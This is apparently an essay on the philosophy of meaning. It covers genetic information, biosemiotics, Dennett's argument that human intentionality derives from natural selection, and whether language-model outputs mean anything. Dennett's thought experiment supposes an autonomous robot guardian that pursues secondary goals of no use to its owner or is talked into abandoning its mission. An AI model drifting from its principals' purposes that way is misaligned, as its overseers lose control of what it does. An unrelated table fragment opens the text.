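| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 96% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If most senders had started with the reverse code, that code would have become established instead. None of the organisms needs to know anything about the others. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that trial-and-error learning and the imitation of successful neighbours can have the same effect.

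They also warn that people are too ready to see signs and tend to describe borderline cases in words that fit only clear ones. In their view, a receiver is not simply everything that happens after a sign, which is a reason to be wary of treating all of development as a receiver.

### The missing sender

Insulin has an obvious sender, the pancreas, but Levy finds no comparable sender for genes. Godfrey-Smith agrees but thinks genes have a real reader, the machinery of transcription and translation. A gene is therefore more like what biologists call a *cue*, something an organism can use as a sign although nothing produced it for that purpose. For example, people use clouds to predict rain.

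Godfrey-Smith raises a difficulty with this comparison. A clever reader, such as a detective, can work out a long story from accidental traces, but a simple mechanism can normally use only simple cues. A ribosome is a simple mechanism, yet genes specify hundreds of amino acids in an order that works, so one would expect them to have an author. He replies that DNA is a special case because of its place in evolution. Mutations happen, some cells leave more descendants than others, and the sequences that remain are worth reading although nobody wrote them. The genome is therefore an "evolve-read" memory rather than a write-read memory like a diary.

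Godfrey-Smith adopts the biologist David Nanney's 1958 comparison of part of the genome's role to that of a library. Cells use this library to make useful proteins. Its contents are more like a remembered song than a remembered fact, because they specify what to make rather than describe how things are. Shea takes the thick-fur variant to represent a cold climate, but Godfrey-Smith would see it only as something like a recipe for a protein.

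The comparison with clouds is still imperfect. Maynard Smith pointed out that a gene, unlike a cloud, has its form because of its effects, much as the receivers' responses shaped the senders' rules in the calculation. But genes lack a mechanism that detects some state of the world and makes a sign in response. For example, nothing in the ancestral foxes detected the cold and produced the thick-fur variant in response.

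Most genes have no sender, but some DNA does. Many bacteria cut short pieces from the DNA of viruses that attack them and insert these pieces into a region of their own chromosome known as CRISPR. RNA copied from the pieces later guides an enzyme that destroys viruses of the same kind. The cell that inserted the piece is the sender and its descendants are the receivers, and none of them has a mind.

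Artiga reports a different solution from Brett Calcott and Ronald Planer, who hold that genes are themselves senders and receivers. Calcott's *The Creation and Reuse of Information in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes information as passing between genes that regulate one another. In the experiment that grew an eye on a fly's leg, for example, the mouse gene would be the sender, its protein the signal, and the fly genes that the protein switched on the receivers. This solution identifies a sender and receivers, but it makes the protein the message. The sequence of bases that people usually call the genetic message becomes part of the equipment for sending it, and the solution leaves open whether CUA stands for leucine.

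### A receiver on its own

The biologist Eva Jablonka defines information without requiring a sender. On her account, as Artiga explains it, something carries information if a receiver has an evolved response to it and differences in its form correspond to differences in the response. The receiver confers the information. DNA qualifies, but so do recipes, alarm calls, the length of the day and the look of the sky. Jablonka accepts that genes then have no special status, and signals with an evolved sender are just one kind of information.

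Jablonka's account captures a difference that Shannon's measure misses. In *Semiotic modelling of biological processes*, Queiroz and El-Hani retell her example of two DNA sequences of the same length that may differ by a single base, though one codes for a working enzyme and the other for a useless chain. For Jablonka, the sequences differ in what they mean to the receiver.

Something does not carry information that can be false just because an organism has evolved to respond to it. When a dark sky brings no rain, a bird that took shelter has wasted its time, but the sky has not misrepresented anything. If genes are like the sky in this respect, any mistake lies in the reader or the outcome, and it is unclear whether a gene can misrepresent anything.

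### Codes with a maker but no interpreter

*Biosemiotics*, the study of living things as users of signs, has two schools, which disagree about whether a cell interprets anything. In *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*, Zhou (2025) recounts how the embryologist Marcello Barbieri resigned as editor of the field's journal at the end of 2012 and founded a separate field, code biology, with eleven colleagues.

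Barbieri (2006), in *Life and semiosis*, argues that genetic information and meaning are as real as the molecular processes of copying and coding that produce them, and so are not metaphors. A code, on his definition, is a set of rules that connects two independent worlds through *adaptors*, such as transfer RNAs, which recognise an item from each world separately. Barbieri, de Beule and Hofmeyr, in *Code Biology*, conclude that leucine is literally the meaning of CUA, just as the letter A is the meaning of dot-dash in Morse. They accept that every code needs a *codemaker*, which they identify as the brain in human culture and as the system of RNA and protein that manufactures proteins in the cell.

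Barbieri and his colleagues do not think that a codemaker has to interpret. In their view, interpretation requires memory, learning and internal representations of the world, which single cells lack, so bacteria decode signals without interpreting them. As evidence, they cite the constancy of the genetic code, which they describe as the same in all creatures and environments since life began. This is an overstatement, since some species of *Mycoplasma* and *Candida* use variant codes. But these exceptions give little support to the view that codemakers interpret, because each lineage applies its own code with little regard for circumstances.

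In a few *E. coli* genes, however, the messenger RNA folds just after a UGA, and the ribosome adds a rare amino acid called selenocysteine there instead of ending the chain. Zhou reports that Barbieri defines interpretation as a choice between meanings that depends on context. By that definition, a cell sometimes does a little interpreting without a mind. Anyone who rejects this conclusion needs something other than dependence on context to distinguish interpreting from decoding.

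Zhou's main objection concerns norms. A code makes some pairings correct and others incorrect, and a theory of codes should explain why. Barbieri could say that the code is a convention that arose as signalling does in Skyrms's models. But Zhou thinks this explanation either eliminates meaning or assumes interpretation from the start, and Barbieri himself insists that natural convention is a different process from natural selection. Barbieri could point to the machinery of the cell, but describing what transfer RNAs do presupposes the rule they are supposed to follow. Or he could say that organisms give codes their meaning, as minds do, but that would make cells interpreters after all.

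The appeal to selection is stronger than Zhou allows. The proper function of a transfer RNA already supplies a standard of correctness without an interpreter. The theory of proper functions appeals only to a history and does not need selection to do physical work, so it can meet the objection Zhou cites from Miguel García-Valdecasas and Terrence Deacon, that natural selection cannot cause functions because it does no physical work and only describes how populations change. Zhou does have a point about origins, because selection can act only where something already reproduces, and the theory gives no norms to whatever came before.

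### Every sign has an interpretant

The rival school follows the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. For Peirce, signification involves a sign, its *object*, and an *interpretant*, which is the effect the sign has on whatever interprets it. Despite its name, the interpretant is not a person. Queiroz and El-Hani apply this to a gene that specifies a protein. The stretch of DNA is the sign, the amino acid sequence is the object, and the rebuilding of the protein's form in a new generation of cells is the interpretant. RNA polymerases and ribosomes do parts of the interpreting for the whole cell.

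On this view, information is a process, and DNA that no cell is using has only the potential for it. The gene for fibronectin, a protein that helps hold tissues together, gives the idea some support because different cells make different versions of the protein from the same DNA. Alternative splicing produces more than 20 versions. Connective tissue cells keep two sections that liver cells leave out, and their version sticks to cells. The liver's version circulates in the blood and helps clots form.

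Jesper Hoffmeyer and Claus Emmeche went further in 1991 and treated the fertilised egg as the subject that makes sense of its DNA. According to Zhou, Barbieri replies that his opponents have merely redefined interpretation so that cells can do it. Much of the quarrel is indeed about the word "interpretation", since Queiroz and El-Hani's interpretant is a regular effect and neither school believes that a ribosome thinks. The substantive issue is Zhou's question about norms. Peirce's followers have an answer that Barbieri lacks, which is that a pairing is right or wrong *for the cell*, but they then have to explain how anything could be right or wrong for a cell.

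### How a molecule could become a message

The physicist Howard Pattee posed the question in the title of a 1969 paper, "How Does a Molecule Become a Message?" He later distinguished laws from rules, in a passage that Waters quotes in *Why Do Sequences Think They Are So Special?* Laws of nature hold everywhere, cannot be evaded and need no structure to carry them out, whereas rules are arbitrary and local, and exist only where some physical structure executes them. The pairing of UGA with tryptophan in *Mycoplasma* is a rule in this sense. Pattee wanted to understand such systems in cells before tackling brains, and said he was no more suggesting that cells have minds than that they have feet. He also doubts that translation involves an interpreter.

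Deacon, an American anthropologist, has tried to show how a molecule could come to be about other molecules through ordinary chemistry. His thought experiment starts with two well-known chemical processes. In *reciprocal catalysis*, each of two reactions makes a product that speeds up the other, so both run faster until the products drift apart. In *self-assembly*, molecules of one kind join spontaneously into a closed shell, as they do in the coats of viruses.

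1. Suppose the reactions also produce the molecules that form shells. A shell will tend to form around the catalysts and keep them together.
2. The reactions inside use up their raw materials and stop.
3. Damage opens the shell. If there are raw materials nearby, the reactions restart and produce more shell, which closes again. If the damage breaks it into several pieces, each may grow into a complete system.
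4. A long molecule such as RNA becomes trapped inside, and catalysts bind along it. The order of its units now affects which catalysts meet and react.
5. If something copies the long molecule, versions whose pattern helps the system to rebuild itself will persist.

The long molecule has become a template. According to Deacon (2023), in *Minimal Properties of a Natural Semiotic System*, it re-presents the constraints that hold the system together, and it survives because of its relation to the other molecules as well as its own chemistry. Copying alone would not make it a representation. Deacon points out that a footprint matches a foot but doesn't represent the foot to the foot, the sand or a passing fly.

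Deacon holds that interpretation begins before there is a template. On his account, the breach in the shell is a sign that the system may be destroyed, and the rebuilding is that sign's interpretant. His critics mostly accept that such a system could exist but dispute his description of it. Tom Froese objects that it only reacts when something outside breaks it. Deacon answers that seeds and spores also wait for outside conditions, and nobody denies that they are alive. Ruth Millikan asked Deacon to explain in everyday terms what he means by an interpretant. He replies, in effect, that it is a response, organised by the system itself, that counters a threat to the system.

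That may include too much. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, and it flares up again after a draught, but few people would say it interprets the draught as a threat. The shell also repairs itself and reproduces, but a chemist could describe each step of the rebuilding without mentioning a threat. The case for interpretation is stronger once there is a template, because a template with the wrong pattern leaves a system that fails to rebuild itself as its ancestors did. But by then natural selection is at work, and Deacon's norms are hard to tell apart from Millikan's.

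Zhou tries to reconcile the two schools by looking at the system at the stage before it has a template, and calls its self-repair "operational interpretation". This self-repair would provide both the mechanism Barbieri demands and the interpreter Peirce's followers demand. Zhou concedes that Barbieri might dismiss this as another redefinition.

### A ribosome, a lock and a person

Deacon's footprint shows that responding to shape is not enough for reading. Wet sand takes a different form for every foot, but no form is wrong, because the sand has no function to fail at. A lock does have a function, and if it opens to a stranger's key, it has failed at what its maker built it to do. The link between shape and response in a lock is also arbitrary, much like the link between a codon and its amino acid, because a locksmith can change the pins to fit a different key. But a lock only distinguishes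 keys that open it from keys that don't. The receptor for a hormone such as insulin is much like a lock, since it fits the hormone and sets off a chain of reactions.

A ribosome, working with transfer RNAs and the enzymes that load them, responds to the 64 codons in 21 ways. It also applies the same rule to sequences that no cell has ever contained, whereas a lock simply doesn't open for a new key.

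| Case | Different responses to different forms? | Can a response be wrong? | Can it take in the message without acting on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet sand and a foot | Yes, without limit | No | No |
| A lock and a key | Two: open or stay shut | Yes, by its maker's standard | No |
| Translation machinery and messenger RNA | Twenty amino acids and a stop | Yes, by the standard of what selection preserved | No |
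| A person and the genome watermarks | Any text in the alphabet | Yes, by what the Venter team meant | Yes |

A reader, then, is a mechanism that responds to different forms in different ways according to a general rule, and has that rule because following it serves, or once served, some function. The sand is not a reader because its responses serve no function, and the lock is a borderline case because it is unclear whether it follows a general rule. Neither requirement involves understanding, so a ribosome and its partners can read a gene in this sense without a mind.

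A person reading the watermarks does more than a ribosome does. If a missing base garbled one of the names, the person could regroup the triplets, recover the name and see that something was missing. A ribosome that meets such a gap in *dnaA* keeps translating. The person can also read the name without acting on it, whereas for the ribosome, reading CUA and adding leucine are the same event.

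## Whether human meaning is itself borrowed from natural selection

A person who notices a gap in a watermark seems to have thoughts that mean something in their own right, while a ribosome that translates past a gap in *dnaA* does not. On the usual view, people give some of this meaning to the marks they make. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) calls derived intentionality "ubiquitous and relatively unproblematic", and cites Searle's remark that our tools are extensions of our purposes. But derived intentionality is unproblematic only if someone has original intentionality for it to derive from.

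*The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009), a blog post about whether a notebook can be part of a mind, quotes Haugeland's argument that something must have original intentionality. He compares derived meaning to the image in a photocopy. The page in the copier may itself be a photocopy, but the image must eventually come from something that isn't one. This shows that the borrowing ends somewhere, but not that it ends in human minds, and Dennett argues in "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" that it does not end there.

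### A coin detector in Panama

Dennett's first example is a vending machine whose owners ship it to Panama. He calls its coin detector a *two-bitser*, from American slang for a quarter. Some slugs put the detector into the same state as a quarter does. The detector follows the laws of physics in both cases, so nothing in its mechanism makes one a success and the other a mistake. We call accepting the slug a mistake because the people who built and use the machine wanted quarters.

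In Panama, where quarter-balboas also put the detector into that state, what the state means depends on why the machine is there. If the drinks franchise chose it to detect quarter-balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If somebody sent it there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once somebody notices that it is useful and puts it to work. Dennett also imagines that the machine's counter reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States and that nobody resets it for the flight. He thinks no hidden fact would settle whether the running total shows that the machine is still detecting quarters, and that we can only ask which description is more useful.

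In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) explains that he picked such a simple device to avoid controversy over what to say about it. Jerry Fodor had told him that the example was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dretske also sided with Searle, and all three think that people are different.

Dennett illustrates the disagreement with a man called Jones, who knows horses and finds himself on a planet that has schmorses instead, animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones looks out of the window and sees one. According to Fodor, Searle and Dretske, there is a fact about what he now thinks, even if no observer can discover it. Either he wrongly believes that he sees a horse, or he rightly believes that he sees a schmorse, or the journey has confused him too much for him to believe either. Dennett thinks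 Jones is like the coin detector, and that once we know his history and surroundings, there may be nothing left to discover about what he thinks.

### A robot with goals of its own

Comparing a coin detector with Jones may seem unfair, because the detector doesn't learn, plan or talk about itself. Dennett's second thought experiment removes these differences. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and a capsule can keep you in hibernation until 2401. The capsule needs protection and energy for four centuries, and you can't count on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if somebody decided to build a freeway there, so you build a giant robot that carries the capsule, looks for energy and moves out of danger.

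Since you will be unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. If other people have the same idea, it will also have to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It will need to monitor its internal states and will be able to report on them. It will work out secondary goals from its main goal of preserving you, and might spend a century on one that does you no good. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. As Dennett understands them, Fodor and the others hold that none of this is real deciding or planning, and that whatever meaning the robot's states have comes from its role as your protector.

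Dennett replies that we are in the same position as the robot. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins described animals as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot see danger or plan an escape, but those that helped build bodies with brains left more copies. Those brains now pursue goals that do nothing for the genes, as when people use contraception. If the robot's meanings come from its owner, ours come from our genes. Dennett calls genes the "Unmeant Meaners", after Aristotle's description of God as the Unmoved Mover.

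Dennett admits that tracing our meaning to our genes is somewhat embarrassing, because talk of what genes want is a standard example of as-if intentionality, and real meaning can hardly depend on a figure of speech. Genes are also stupid, and they benefit from the design of bodies without doing any of the designing. He therefore moves the source of our meaning from the genes to natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature.

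### The argument in steps

1. If somebody designs a thing to serve their ends, its states have only derived intentionality, however clever it is.
2. Natural selection designed human beings.
3. As far as meaning is concerned, design by natural selection is like design by a person.
4. Therefore human intentionality is derived.

Dennett's opponents hold the first premise, and they can escape the conclusion by giving it up. Searle can do so easily, since he allows that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think. On that view, original meaning depends on a thing's causal powers and not on who designed it, so our origin in natural selection has no bearing on whether our meaning is borrowed. The argument works only against someone who denies the robot original meaning *because* it has a designer.

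Dretske gives up the premise in a different way. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not have it when first made. On his account, an internal state gets its own function when the system learns to use it to deal with its surroundings. The robot's states may therefore come to mean things that its engineers never assigned to them. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends and mistakes start to count. Dennett adds that if trial and error during one lifetime can give a state a function, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same. A newly hatched cuckoo, for example, rolls the other eggs out of the nest without having learnt to, and this behaviour plainly has a purpose.

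Dennett's comparison of learning with selection is persuasive, but it doesn't show that human meaning is borrowed from selection. When the robot learns to recognise a new source of energy, it doesn't receive an existing thought about that source from the learning process. If selection works the same way, it too produces meaning where there was none.

### Whether selection designs anything

The second premise looks like ordinary biology. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) says he was "dumfounded" that philosophers were so willing to dismiss it. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) argues that comparing selection to a designer misunderstands how selection works.

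One of Nanay's objections comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who held that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them a useful new trait. The other dies, and the survivor passes the trait on to a daughter. The daughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, and her uncle's death had nothing to do with it. Karen Neander replied that selection does help to explain traits that build up over many rounds. This seems right for anything as complicated as a brain. Later mutations could improve on earlier ones only in animals that already had the earlier ones, and selection had made such animals common.

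Nanay's other objection applies even if Neander is right. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or others of its type, to open them. A person's heart is for pumping because selection favoured hearts that pumped, but this requires the person's heart to be of the same type as those earlier hearts. We can't define the type by function, because function is what we want to explain. Shape doesn't work either, since a bird's heart has two separate ventricles, a fish's heart is a single pump, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent is too broad, because it would put an eagle's wing in the same type as the ancient amphibian foreleg it descends from. If we count only recent ancestors, Nanay thinks we will need function again to decide how recent they must be.

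This last step seems too quick. We could take the ancestors of an eagle's wing over some fixed period, such as the last ten thousand generations, and ask what they did that led to more copies. They helped eagles to fly, and we can establish this without first classifying any of them as wings. The choice of period is rough but not circular. The objection would also prove too much, since it would rule out selected functions for hearts as well as minds. Genes are the easiest case to defend, because cells copy them directly and a biologist can trace the copies without asking what they are for.

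### Whether selection has anything to lend

The third premise is the weakest. A person who designs a robot already has thoughts about the future and about what could harm the capsule, whereas natural selection has no thoughts. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, illustrates this with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also happen to have elaborate roots, so she ends up with elaborate roots too, but she selects *for* price because price is what she has in mind. "Natural selection doesn't have a mind", Fodor writes, so it has nothing in mind when it favours one frog over another.

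Dennett agrees with Fodor that there is "no representation at all in the process of natural selection". But Fodor also concludes that without a mind, nothing determines which of two linked traits selection favoured. For example, if all the small dark things that fly past a frog are flies, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at dark dots will eat equally well. A correspondent in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007) replies that two traits can occur together when only one of them helps cause a reproductive advantage. Flies nourish frogs because of what they are made of, while a lead pellet also looks like a dark dot but does the frog no good. So selection can favour a trait because of one effect and not another, even though nobody has either effect in mind.

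Rosenberg points out that a gene's effects, unlike the contents of beliefs, are the same however we describe them. Dennett replies that the missing sensitivity to description reappears one level up, in what selection favours a thing for, and he thinks this makes selection a good deal like a mind. One of his examples is a loading enzyme that makes only about one error in 3,000, because it removes most of the amino acids it has attached by mistake. The enzyme does not recognize them as errors, but it has the ability to remove them only because they were errors. In Dennett's view, natural selection therefore "recognizes" errors as errors.

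But explanations depend on how we describe things even where nothing resembles a mind. Suppose that a storm breaks a window and is also the first item on the evening news. Saying that the storm had strong winds explains why the window broke, but saying that it was the first item on the news doesn't, though both describe the same storm. Dennett's example shows that it matters how we describe what selection favoured, but not that selection is *about* anything.

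Dennett also holds that engineers and natural selection differ only in degree, since some dull engineers simply adopt whatever solution occurs to them. But even a dull engineer wants something before the device exists. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that the notion of Mother Nature's *beliefs* is unnecessary, because everything we say about her can be restated in terms of which organisms reproduce more successfully. He quotes an earlier paper in which Dennett discusses birds that pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from their chicks. Dennett asks who understood why this works, if not the bird, and answers that Mother Nature did, "That is to say: nobody."

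Whether our meaning is borrowed from natural selection therefore depends on what "borrowed" means. According to a comment on *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH*, Haugeland counted intentionality as derived only if it came from something else *with the same content*. The printed word "horse" has derived intentionality in this sense because it gets its meaning from people who already think about horses. A human thought about horses isn't derived from selection in this sense, because selection contained no thought about horses to inherit. In another comment on the same post, the philosopher Fred Adams distinguishes between *causally* and *semantically* derived content. Every thought has causes, including evolutionary ones, but content is semantically derived only when a mind imposes its meaning on a symbol.

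In reply to an earlier attack by Fodor, Dennett praised Darwin's theory for explaining how meaning can come "by incremental steps, out of the meaningless" (abstract of *Granny versus mother nature*). That explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that our meaning is borrowed from natural selection, because a meaningless process has no meaning to borrow.

### Facts about meaning without an interpreter

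Even if human meaning is not borrowed from natural selection, Dennett could still be right that there is often no fact about what a person means. He argues that we discover functions by interpreting organisms as if a sensible designer had made them, and that two interpretations can be equally good. A panda, for example, strips bamboo with a "thumb" that developed from a wrist bone. Dennett thinks it is no more really a wrist bone than a thumb, because its real function is not written down anywhere, and that the same is true of meanings.

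Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, shares Dennett's view that we must understand minds through natural selection, but she rejects this conclusion. In Dennett's terms, we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, and the *design stance* when we assume it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect a smoke alarm to sound if there is smoke. He thinks the intentional stance is more basic, even in biology, whereas Millikan thinks the design stance is, because when we attribute beliefs to an animal we are guessing at what selection designed its brain to do. What selection favoured is a matter of history, so although the evidence may have disappeared, the answer would then be unknown rather than indeterminate.

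She accepts that history sometimes gives an unclear answer. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. Being a speck plays no part in how a frog benefits from its catch, so the signal from the frog's eye doesn't mean "dark speck", but there is no principled way to choose between "fly", "food" and "protein". She considers these uncertainties local. Dennett's doubts about meaning rest partly on the theory that a person's beliefs get their meaning from one another, so that a change in how we interpret one can spread to all the rest. Nothing in natural selection resembles this network of beliefs, so uncertainty about the frog doesn't spread to the peacock.

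Millikan is also less strict than Fodor about cases like Jones's. She says our abilities to recognise things work properly only in conditions like those in which they evolved, and a planet of schmorses doesn't provide them. If Jones stayed there and came to apply one concept to both animals, his thought might become equivocal, like a name that somebody uses for a pair of twins without knowing there are two. She insists only that there is a fact about which mental states have a definite content, which have an indefinite one, and which have none.

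Her view and Dennett's both have the uncomfortable consequence that we could be wrong about what we mean, if history or surroundings help to determine it. A robot's designer doesn't have to ask the robot what its states mean, and on both views our own opinion about what we mean isn't infallible either. Dennett finds the opposite intuition in the philosopher Saul Kripke's book on following rules, where a speaker protests that he surely knows directly that by "plus" he means addition.

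### A lender or a source

Dennett's comparison between people and robots allows two conclusions. One is that all intentionality is derived, since our tools get theirs from us and we get ours from natural selection. The other is that natural selection is a source of original intentionality, because the intentionality it produces doesn't come from any earlier meaning.

If Haugeland's photocopy argument is sound, not all intentionality can be derived. Dennett accepts that the chain has to end, and says that if anything has original intentionality, then that of natural selection "deserves the honor". He takes this process to be real but blind. Genes would then have derived meaning, as the watermarks do, but that meaning would not come from a mind. Showing that DNA's meaning is derived would therefore not help a design theorist, because human meaning would also be derived from the same mindless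 process. However, natural selection would need some meaning of its own before it could pass any on, and nothing in Dennett's account of it supplies that meaning.

If natural selection is a source, human thoughts have original intentionality despite their evolutionary history. *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance* (1994) also concludes, against Dennett, that we are the Unmeant Meaners. But some genes are too, if Shea is right. The thick-fur variant in foxes represents a cold climate, and no earlier thought or sign about the cold gave it this content. Its content is therefore original, but not intrinsic, since the same sequence with a different history could represent thorns or nothing at all.

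Suppose a farmer breeds foxes for their fur, and the thick-fur variant becomes common in her pens only because she keeps the cubs with the thickest coats. If the variant carries the instruction "grow thick fur", it does so because she already wanted thick fur.

| | If selection lends meaning | If selection is a source of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Thick-fur variant in wild foxes | Derived from selection | Original |
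| The same variant on the farm | Derived from the farmer, whose meaning derives from selection | Derived from the farmer |
| The farmer's wish for thick fur | Derived from selection | Original |
| The team's names in the watermarks | Derived from the team, whose meaning derives from selection | Derived from the team |

The source view fits these cases better because it distinguishes the farm variant from the wild one by whether someone had its content in mind beforehand. A wild cub and a farmed cub could carry the same sequence of bases, but only the farmed cub's instruction would be borrowed.

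One could also drop the distinction between original and derived meaning. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does this by identifying intentionality with a finite structure, in silicon or living tissue, that produces correct and independent outputs over some range of questions. The structure's origin then doesn't affect whether it has intentionality. But the definition depends on which outputs count as correct, and the same coin detector gives correct outputs in one country and mistaken ones in another. An account that ignores history and use needs some other way to determine which outputs are correct.

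On the source view, having original meaning does not show that something has a mind, so Fodor and Searle cannot use it to separate people from genes. According to Dennett, people have the additional ability to represent their own reasons, which gives them foresight. The farmer can expect thick coats to be a problem in a hot summer and breed for thinner ones in advance, which natural selection cannot do.

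## Whether the meaning of an AI system's words comes only from its users

A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a neural network that continues a piece of text. People usually understand the sentences it produces. Whether those sentences mean anything apart from the readers' understanding is much like the question about DNA, except that the words already had meanings before the model existed, and the model has designers. Like the farmer who breeds foxes for their fur, the companies that build chatbots decide what counts as a good result and adjust the system until they get it, without writing the finished product line by line.

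### Words, states and speakers

Suppose a chatbot prints "A bat can fly." Someone who says that the meaning of this sentence is borrowed could be claiming any of the following:

- The words on the screen have their meaning from English, a language that people made.
- The states inside the model are about bats only because people interpret them that way.
- The model itself means nothing by the sentence.

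People often argue that an AI system's words get their meaning from the people who use them, and conclude that the system has no states about anything or means nothing by what it says. But a child who says "bat" takes the word from English, and she has thoughts about bats and means something by what she says, so borrowing words doesn't show that a speaker has no thoughts. A photocopier prints meaningful words without having any states about bats. If Shea is right about foxes, the genetic variant for thick fur represents a cold climate although nobody means anything by it. A model could likewise have states about bats without meaning anything by its sentences.

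The meaning of an AI system's words could come from several groups of people. Users interpret the sentences, millions of writers produced the text the model learned from, and engineers chose which results to reward.

### The case that the meaning is borrowed

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives the examples of a pocket calculator that shows "844$" and a washing machine that shows "End". The displays have meaning for us but not for the machines. Keshet takes a similar view of language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. That objective rewards capturing statistical regularities in language and doesn't refer to truth or to the things the text describes.

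The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic version of this worry in 1990. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad called this the *symbol grounding problem*.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the idea to language models. In their thought experiment, a very clever octopus taps an undersea cable that two people on neighbouring islands use to send each other telegrams. It has never seen a coconut, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away if asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, final version 2026), Coelho Mollo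 and Millière point out that models now often answer such questions plausibly. The example therefore has to rely on the intuition that even perfect replies from the octopus would not be about coconuts.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument in place of the intuition. It has two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and beliefs.
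2. Language models don't have intentions and beliefs of that kind.

If both are true, a chatbot's "A bat can fly" has no literal meaning, not even a borrowed one.

They defend the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. Her listeners' interpretation would have made it true, so her intention must have settled what "bat" meant.

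They then extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words to the conventions of one of them. In Britain, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car, but in Canada it is about footwear. Speakers can't mean whatever they like. Sita could not use the sentence to talk about a car in Toronto, because she would have no reason to expect anyone to understand. But she still has to intend one set of conventions rather than another. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that a thought about the animal, not the cricket bat, leads her to say "bat".

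To support the second premise, they describe how models work. Software first splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words chosen by how often they occur, not by what they mean. It gives each token a number, which the model turns into a *vector*, a long list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. The same sort of network can also process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it distinguishes these from text. When somebody asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she works out which places the names refer to, remembers the subway line and tells them. A model calculates which token is likely to come next, picks one with some randomness, and repeats the process.

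Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers find an AI system's words meaningful because they treat them as if a competent speaker had written them. They call this *ersatz* meaning. The pretence is useful because it often leads to true beliefs.

The point about "bat" applies only to the first step of the calculation, however. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which have many layers. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that each layer replaces a word's vector with a weighted mixture that includes the vectors of the surrounding words. After a few layers, "bat" has a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model prints next.

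For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention connects an internal representation to behaviour. If the cave vector represents flying animals, the model seems to have something like this. They can answer that vectors, like marks on paper, allow infinitely many interpretations. But this answer assumes that the model's states are about nothing unless somebody interprets them, so their second premise depends on that claim and can't support it.

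### Words that come with a history

Many philosophers reject the first premise, at least in its strong form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, start with a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, saying that he proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke repeats this to a friend. Kurt Gödel actually proved it, so Luke has said something false, and he could have done so only if his word "Peano" referred to Peano. Yet his one belief about Peano fits Gödel better.

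The word refers to Peano because Luke got it from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants whose tracks in the sand happened to form the same sentence would not have said anything. These cases illustrate *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In another well-known example, someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms, because other people in their language community can tell them apart.

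Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a model that learns from the same false sentence. They argue that people who say models receive only meaningless strings overlook the history that connects those strings with Peano. Given that history, a model might be more like Luke than like the ants. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write competently, most of us would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano, although he has never met a person or seen a number on a blackboard.

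They don't claim to have settled the matter, since it depends on whether a model counts as part of the community. They also distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers to anything by using them, and they don't address the second question.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with a remark by Saul Kripke, one of externalism's founders, that someone who learns a name has to intend to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need some such intention, but say it has to be undemanding enough for small children to have. They consider it an open question whether a model could have it.

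When Griffiths's careless biotechnologist inserts CCC and expects leucine, the cell still adds proline. The cell's machinery determines what the codon specifies, much as a community's practice might determine what a word refers to. Words are less rigid than codons, since Sita's intention does affect what "bat" means. But if intentions only select among meanings that a word already has, text without an intention behind it is at worst ambiguous, and context could often remove the ambiguity. Similarly, in *E. coli*, a fold in the messenger RNA determines whether UGA ends the chain or adds selenocysteine, without the cell intending either.

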